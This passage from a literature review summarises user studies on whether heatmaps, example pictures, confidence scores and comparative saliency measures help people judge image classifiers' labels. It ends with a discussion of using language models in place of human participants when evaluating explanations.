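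Shen and Huang suggest that the heatmaps may have been inaccurate, hard to interpret or especially poor when the classifier was wrong. Showing five heatmaps at once may also have confused people. The random options probably helped the group without heatmaps, because the wrong label was often the only option that resembled the picture. That group might have had less of an advantage if several options had resembled it.

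### Heatmaps, similar pictures and confidence scores

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether explanations help people decide to accept or reject a named label. Neither HIVE nor Shen and Huang tested this. Each of the 320 lay users saw a picture, a ResNet-34 network's label for it and the network's confidence score, then decided whether the label was right. About half judged ImageNet labels, and the rest judged labels from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds.

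One group saw nothing else. The others also saw one of these:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation
- the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class, chosen by comparing features in the network's last convolutional layer
- a heatmap of the most conspicuous object, made by a separate network that ignored the classifier

Before each question, every participant saw a definition of the predicted class and three typical pictures of it. Even the group without explanations therefore had examples for comparison, so the experiment tested whether adding similar pictures helped more than typical ones alone.

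The test pictures came in equal thirds: natural photographs with right labels, natural photographs with wrong labels, and adversarial pictures, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier give a wrong label. The accuracy over all three kinds was:

| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
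| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar pictures helped significantly more than Grad-CAM, which was not significantly better than the heatmap that ignored the classifier. On dog images, both similar pictures and extremal perturbation were significantly worse than the confidence score alone.

The share of wrong labels affects these results. About two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on dogs. Any explanation that makes people more willing to accept labels therefore tends to lower their scores on such a test.

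The natural photographs give a different picture:

| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Conspicuous object | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
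| Three similar pictures | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, similar pictures helped people accept more correct labels and reject more wrong ones, though the rejection rate for wrong labels rose by only 2.5 points. On dogs, similar pictures made people accept more labels, both correct and wrong. People accepted two thirds of the wrong labels with similar pictures, compared with 58% when they had only the confidence score.

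Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate each group would be if natural photographs of each kind appeared as often as they do in the full collections. On dogs, people shown similar pictures had the highest estimated accuracy, at 82.9%. The next best was a rule that involved no people and accepted every label with a confidence of at least 0.5, which scored 81.1%. People shown similar pictures came first, even though they caught fewer mistakes, because they accepted more of the labels that were correct and had high confidence. The classifier gives such labels to about 71% of these dog photographs. People shown similar pictures accepted 97.5% of them, compared with 86.7% for people who had only the confidence score.

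On natural ImageNet photographs, the same kind of estimate was 80.8% for the automatic rule, 84.8% for people shown the confidence score, and up to 88.8% for people shown heatmaps. Much of the benefit came from people's own knowledge of everyday objects.

Results for the two collections differed most on the adversarial pictures. Showing people similar pictures worked best on ImageNet, where they rejected 75.1% of the wrong labels, but the confidence score alone worked best on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the similar pictures often showed a breed so close to the true one that lay users couldn't tell them apart.

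Eleven machine learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six who saw similar pictures judged 76.7% of the labels correctly, and the five who saw Grad-CAM judged 68.0%. With so few people, one or two unusually good or careless participants could account for much of the gap.

None of the explanations in this study was model-agnostic, since even the similar pictures depended on an inner layer of the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues tried SHAP in a pilot but dropped it because its heatmaps were too noisy. Many services return a confidence score, so their users could at least use that.

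### Choosing better examples

Pictures from the predicted class can look convincing even when the label is wrong, because a classifier tends to confuse classes that look alike. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) reports that, in a test with 709 users, people rejected 33.2% of wrong bird labels when they saw the nearest training pictures and 41.2% when they saw no explanation.

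People rejected 53.5% of the wrong labels with CHM-Corr, a classifier that compares matching patches and draws boxes around the five pairs that count most. The groups judged different classifiers on different pictures, which weakens comparisons between them. A better comparison showed the same CHM-Corr examples with and without the boxes. On birds, people were significantly more accurate overall with the boxes (69.7%) than without them (65.7%). On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and the people who saw no explanation did best.

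An explanation can also show alternatives to the predicted label. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared showing five pictures of the predicted bird species with showing one picture of each of the five most probable species. Sixty people judged whether labels were correct, and half of the labels were wrong.

| Examples shown | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted | Overall |
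|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted species only | 22.3% | 91.0% | 54.6% |
| Five most probable species | 49.3% | 79.8% | 64.6% |

Seeing similar species more than doubled the share of mistakes that people caught, but it also made them reject more correct labels. The classifier in this study labeled 88.6% of bird photographs correctly. If people kept the same acceptance rates at that accuracy, they would judge about 76% of labels correctly when shown five species and 83% when shown one, compared with 88.6% if they accepted every label. The five-species explanation is therefore worthwhile only where missing a mistake is considerably worse than questioning a correct label.

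Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, looked for examples that reveal mistakes without this drawback. They used handwritten digits in Kannada, a script of southern India that their participants were unlikely to know. Their method, FGNS, picks typical examples of the predicted digit instead of the ones closest to the picture being classified.

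FGNS first builds a prototype $P_c$ for each digit by taking the median of every pixel across the training pictures. It uses LIME to find segments that often matter for the digit, and then checks their importance across many pictures. The resulting masks $M^i$ mark the regions to compare. FGNS shows the three training pictures $N$ with the lowest value of

$$L = \rho \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert M^i \odot (N - P_c) \rVert_2^2$$

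where $\rho$ is a constant. The new picture doesn't appear in this formula. If FGNS ranks all the training pictures of a digit, it will therefore show the same three examples for every picture given that label. They work as a reference chart for the digit more than as an explanation of one decision.

In the experiment, 98 people judged 36 labels, half of them wrong, with either FGNS examples or ordinary nearest neighbours. They rated how correct each label was from 1 to 5. Wrong labels got an average rating of 2.49 with FGNS and 2.83 with nearest neighbours, a significant improvement because lower ratings are better for wrong labels. The average ratings for right labels were almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35. Overall, people judged 70% of labels correctly with FGNS and 65% with nearest neighbours, and they were about three seconds faster per picture with FGNS.

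Although one group caught more mistakes, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Nobody judged labels without examples, so we can't tell from the study how much either kind of example helped. The digits were also clean and centred, so a median of all training pictures makes a recognisable digit. A median of bird photographs in different poses would probably be a blur.

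### Doctors reading scans

Doctors can compare a classifier's label with their own reading, so an explanation might help them notice something they missed. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues tested this in *Fool Me Once?* (2024) with 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. The classifier was right in 70% of cases.

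Written explanations led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heatmap reduced it, and the two together were the most useful explanation overall. Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, which is different from whether it reflected the network's reasoning.

Explanations with mostly correct details helped people when the system's suggestion was right but misled them when the suggestion was wrong. In one case, the system wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and participants tended to agree with the suggestion when its explanation was one the radiologists had rated highly. In another, poor explanations for a wrong suggestion helped people notice the mistake. Making explanations more accurate could therefore increase over-reliance, unless the classifier's mistakes also come with visibly worse explanations.

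Heatmaps may add little even for specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the classifier's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant. Since the surgeons completed the three conditions in that order, practice may have contributed to the gains.

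### Warnings about likely mistakes

People might do better with a direct warning than with an explanation they have to judge themselves. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) tested such warnings for models that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers in words. People saw scores for how well the explanation matched the picture and how well it distinguished the answer from alternatives. On one set of questions, showing the product of the two scores improved people's accuracy by 11.1% and reduced over-reliance by 15.4%.

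A heatmap could supply a similar warning if it looked different when the classifier was wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, examined this without human readers. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding that a network reported, they measured how strongly the heatmap was concentrated on the chest:

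$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heatmap inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the picture that the region covers}}$$

If 80% of the heatmap lies in a region that covers half of the picture, $E$ is 1.6. The researchers then checked whether right reports had higher values than wrong ones. The table shows the results for the convolutional network. A figure of 0.5 means that a measure doesn't separate right reports from wrong ones at all, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

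| Measure | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the logit from the decision threshold | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Concentration of the Grad-CAM heatmap | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Concentration of the LIME heatmap | 0.496 | 0.411 | 0.600 |

The network's confidence, measured by the distance from the threshold, was the better indicator of errors at all three sites. LIME's heatmaps were somewhat informative in Hanoi, but at Stanford the wrong reports tended to have the more concentrated heatmaps, so a rule learned at one hospital could fail at another. Adding the Grad-CAM measure to a detector based on confidence did not meaningfully improve it for either network at any site, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse for the convolutional network.

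This measure is crude, because a heatmap can fall on the chest but highlight the wrong part of a lung, which a radiologist might notice. Still, it tests the common advice to distrust a classifier when its heatmap highlights the wrong place. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reported findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated Grad-CAM heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by heatmap raised the share of wrong findings slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

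## Does higher fidelity make an explanation more useful to people?

Researchers who introduce an explanation method usually show that it beats older methods on fidelity tests. They assume that the closer an explanation is to what the classifier does, the better people will understand the classifier. Even a perfect fidelity test would not show whether this is true, and there was little direct evidence on it before 2026.

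### Why comparing methods can't settle it

Colin and colleagues found only a weak relation between deletion scores and usefulness. In HIVE and the study by Nguyen and colleagues, automatic scores were a poor guide to how well people judged labels. Kares and colleagues expected fidelity to matter especially in their study because participants had to predict the classifier's behaviour from heatmaps. Some automatic measures were related to participants' performance, but often in a counterintuitive way.

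Fidelity may still matter despite these results. Replacing Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM changes a heatmap's fidelity, but it also turns thin outlines into smooth blobs. If people then do better, the cause could be the fidelity, the simplicity or the shape, and comparing a handful of methods isn't enough to separate the three. The methods' fidelity scores are also often close together, so a real effect could be too small to detect.

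*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier experiments that compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones in tasks such as identifying birds. The wrong explanations made people perform worse. But the experiments measured how well people did a task with an AI's help, so the explanations may have changed people's trust in the AI rather than their understanding of it. They also tested only the two extremes, while a real heatmap is usually somewhere in between.

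### An experiment that changed only the correctness

Baer and colleagues used curves instead of photographs. Each curve had 200 points and varied randomly. At a random position, the researchers added a 30-point-wide peak for class A or valley for class B. The curve's random bumps were a similar size, so the added peak or valley was hard to spot by eye. A heatmap over the curve marked where it was. Instead of using a real classifier, the researchers presented the true class as an AI's decision, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation looked like.

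Shifting the highlighted stretch left or right made the heatmaps less correct. At 85% correctness, 85% of the stretch still covered the added shape and the rest covered a meaningless part of the curve next to it. The colours, smoothness and noise level stayed the same.

The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw heatmaps of only one level. They predicted the AI's class for 20 practice curves, with feedback after each one, and then for 20 test curves without feedback, where guessing would score 50%. The heatmaps stayed visible during the test, unlike in Colin and colleagues' study. This didn't give away the answer, because the highlighted place was equally likely to contain a peak or a valley.

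| Correctness of the heatmaps | People | Average accuracy | People who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower with heatmaps at 70% correctness than with fully correct ones, and 16.5 points lower at 55%. Both differences were clearly significant, as was the 8.1-point drop from 85% to 70% (p = 0.006). The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, with an estimated loss of 6.6. From 70% to 55%, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a loss of ten points or more.

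Baer and colleagues think this pattern points to a threshold between 100% and 70%, but a steady decline would fit the averages about as well. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in the first two steps, and by 70% it was within five points of guessing, so it could hardly fall further. The small difference between 70% and 55% doesn't show that people tolerate errors in that range, because the heatmaps had already stopped helping most of them.

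The averages also don't show how sharply participants split. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people correctly predicted the AI's output on at least 16 of the 20 test curves, while many others did little better than chance. When heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

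More than half of the participants scored below 16 even with perfect heatmaps. The heatmaps showed where to look, but participants still had to work out that peaks and valleys mattered. Of the 23 people who predicted well, 12 described the right rule, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule without being able to put it into words.

People's own impressions were a poor guide to whether they had understood. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 37% of the group with 55% correct heatmaps, although their predictions were barely better than guesses. Ratings of the explanations correlated consistently with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and even then only modestly (0.28 to 0.43).

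### From curves to photographs

The experiment is good evidence that fidelity can matter a great deal when people have no other information to rely on. With photographs, they can usually also use what they know about the subject. If a heatmap is slightly off a husky's head, a viewer who knows dogs can guess what it was meant to mark, so a moderate error may do less harm than it did with the curves. The result may be more relevant to images the viewer can't interpret well, such as medical scans shown to a layperson, but Baer and colleagues tested only curves.

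The percentages measure overlap with a known answer, so they don't correspond to scores on a deletion test either. Real heatmaps also have errors other than a sideways shift, such as missing the snow that a classifier relies on.

Another difference is that the simulated AI was always right, so a heatmap that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. A faithful heatmap for the classifier that recognised wolves by snow marks the snow, which is the wrong evidence for identifying a wolf. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately. Their experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the poor ones misled people or just didn't help them.

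### Why husky, and why not another breed?

A faithful heatmap can also be unhelpful because it answers a different question from the reader's. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies these questions by whether they concern a label alone ("Why husky?") or a comparison ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and by whether they concern a single class, such as huskies, or a group of classes, such as dogs.

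Suppose a dog's nose adds 4 to the logit for "husky" and 4 to the logit for "shih-tzu", while its blue eyes add 2 to "husky" and nothing to "shih-tzu". A heatmap for "Why husky?" is brightest on the nose. A heatmap for "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" should mark only the eyes. Both heatmaps are faithful, but the first would mislead someone who wants to know why the classifier chose husky over shih-tzu.

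Elisha and colleagues argue that most fidelity tests address only the simplest question. A deletion test, for example, tracks the score of one class as parts of the picture are removed. They propose four more measures, each computed by blacking out the most important 10% to 90% of the picture in steps and taking the area under the resulting curve.

| Question | Measure | Regions covered | Sign of a good explanation |
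|---|---|---|---|
| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | CCS | Evidence for shih-tzu over husky | Husky keeps a large lead over shih-tzu |
| Why husky and not other dogs? | CGC | Evidence for husky over other dogs | Husky falls and other dogs rise |
| Why dog? | PGS | Evidence for dogs in general | Dog breeds fall on average |
| Why dog and not cat? | CGS | Evidence for dogs over cats | Dogs fall and cats rise |

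Let $A$ be the predicted class, $B$ the class it is compared with, and $x_\alpha$ the picture with the fraction $\alpha$ covered. If $d_c$ is the drop in the probability of class $c$ and $\bar{d}_G$ is the average drop over a group $G$, the measures are

$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\bigl[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\bigr], \qquad \text{CGC} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\bigl[\tfrac{1}{2}(d_A - \bar{d}_G)\bigr]$$

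$$\text{PGS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\bigl[\bar{d}_G\bigr], \qquad \text{CGS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\bigl[\tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{d}_G - \bar{d}_H)\bigr]$$

In CGC, $G$ contains the other members of the predicted class's group. In CGS, $H$ is the group that $G$ is compared with.

CCS may barely distinguish a good heatmap from a bad one when the classifier is already confident. If the classifier gives "husky" 0.90 and "shih-tzu" 0.05, the lead of "husky" over "shih-tzu" is already 0.85 and can't rise above 1. A heatmap that marked an irrelevant corner would leave the lead at 0.85 until the covered area reached the dog, so it could score nearly as well as one that marked the real evidence for "shih-tzu".

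Elisha and colleagues adapted existing methods to each question, for example by applying Grad-CAM to the difference between two logits. These are some of the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | CCS (higher is better) | CGC (higher is better) | PGS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 11.41 | 25.07 | 5.38 | 46.17 |
| Score-CAM | 14.59 | 22.10 | 4.40 | 41.66 |
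| Grad-CAM | 14.73 | 22.64 | 4.52 | 42.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18.45 | 13.48 | 2.68 | 27.64 |
| SHAP | 20.29 | 15.91 | 3.32 | 33.16 |

IIA, which extends Integrated Gradients to several layers of the network, came first on every measure. Several of the researchers who ran the comparison had also developed IIA. Although the question that each heatmap addressed had changed, the new measures rank the methods almost as deletion does, with only adjacent methods swapping places, so the old test missed little about which methods were better in this comparison.

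The paper also concludes that questions about groups are easier to explain, because PGS and CGS were higher than CCS and CGC. But the four formulas measure different things, so their values aren't comparable. The scale of the published scores is also unclear. By the printed formula, PGS averages over at least five classes whose probabilities sum to at most 1, so it can't exceed 0.2, or 20%.

The versions of these methods in the paper all need access to the network, but an auditor with only its outputs can ask a comparative question too. The Shapley value of a segment for the difference between two class scores is simply the difference between its two Shapley values:

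$$\phi_i(f_A - f_B) = \phi_i(f_A) - \phi_i(f_B)$$

The same holds for LIME's coefficients if both regressions use the same altered pictures, weights and segments.

Comparative heatmaps might have suited the task with the two kinds of fox, but they would still have shown only a location. Elisha and colleagues did not test their measures on people, so a better score on any of them has not yet been shown to mean a more useful explanation.

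### Language models in place of people

Researchers rely on automatic scores partly because experiments with people are slow and expensive. Some have proposed replacing human participants with language models. De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated one earlier user study this way and reproduced most of its conclusions, although the results varied between models.

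In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) turned forward simulation into an automatic test for text classifiers. A language model reads a description of the task, studies examples of the classifier's decisions with explanations, and then predicts the classifier's decisions on new texts without explanations. They ran 24,560 versions of the test with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. They intended such results to guide later studies with people, not replace them.

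A stand-in doesn't have to match people's scores to rank explanations correctly. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers that still agree on which of two rooms is warmer. If $\mu_i$ is people's average score with explanation $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is the stand-in's error, the order is certain to be right when

$$\lvert \epsilon_i - \epsilon_j \rvert < \lvert \mu_i - \mu_j \rvert$$

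People in the curve experiment scored 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps and 62.5% with heatmaps that were 85% correct. A language model that scored 90% and 85% would be 21 and 22.5 points too high but would still rank the two kinds of heatmap correctly. A model that scored 90% and 91% would rank them in the wrong order. Small differences between explanations are therefore the hardest for a language model to reproduce.

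Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models on adaptations of five human studies. The models' results had an average rank correlation of 0.65 with the human results, ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. Three of the studies compared only three conditions, and half of the six possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.5, so the average is weaker evidence than it appears. None of the studies used heatmaps of photographs, and the models received feature importance as written numbers.

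### How a stand-in can bypass the explanation

If a language model can already do the classifier's task, it can predict many labels without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, looked for this shortcut with six text datasets and four language models of up to about 15 billion parameters. They compared three kinds of explanation, including LIME's word weights. In each of 50 repetitions per setting, the language model could study 20 of the classifier's decisions and had to predict 20 others. Half of the classifier's decisions were wrong, so always giving the true label would score about 50%.

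For three of the four models, concept-based explanations generally raised scores by only one to three points. LIME's weights helped significantly with just one model, and written reasons didn't help significantly with any. The fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, tended to do worse with explanations.

The models also scored above 70% on several collections when given only the task and the names of the classes, with no information about the classifier. To score that high, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the same ambiguous texts misled both. Their predictions with different prompts, including this one, were the same 77% to 90% of the time.

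The shortcut was clearest on IMDB film reviews, where the models labeled the reviews directly instead of predicting the classifier's labels. Given only the task description and class names, they gave the true label more than 90% of the time, but they matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time, whatever they were shown. Telling a model explicitly to imitate the classifier did not help and generally lowered its score.

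In another case, one method described the concept that counted against "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while another described the concept in its favour with "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods had the same average test score on those professions, 71.2%, even though a person would probably find the second description far more informative.

*ConSim* tried to block the shortcut by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_0", but Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another one. They added an explanation designed only to reveal the hidden name, for example by linking "Class_0" with "surgeon". It scored highest of all the concept explanations, 13.8 points above no explanation, although it gave the model no information about how the classifier decides. When the class names were visible, the same explanation made almost no difference.

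These results don't prove that the models ignored the explanations, and larger models or ones that reason step by step might use them more. Kenny and colleagues, who included larger models, had a similar problem with one text task, where the models did so well without explanations that adding them could help only slightly. A model that can recognise huskies could likewise classify photographs without using the explanations.

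Poché and colleagues recommend unfamiliar or difficult tasks, more examples of the classifier's mistakes, several language models, and, as a control, an empty explanation that reveals only the label. The curves from Baer and colleagues would also be a useful check. People's accuracy fell when the heatmaps shifted, so a language model whose accuracy stays the same isn't using the heatmaps as people did.

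Passing that check would still not show that people can follow an explanation. A language model may have no difficulty reading a tree with 32 leaves or a list of 300 prototypes, while the people in the LIMEtree pilot study struggled with eight leaves. Hong and Roth (2026) used both people and language models as predictors when they tested language models' explanations of their own answers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Using both on at least part of the material is a sensible compromise, because it shows whether the language model's predictions match people's for that kind of explanation before anyone relies on it for the rest.
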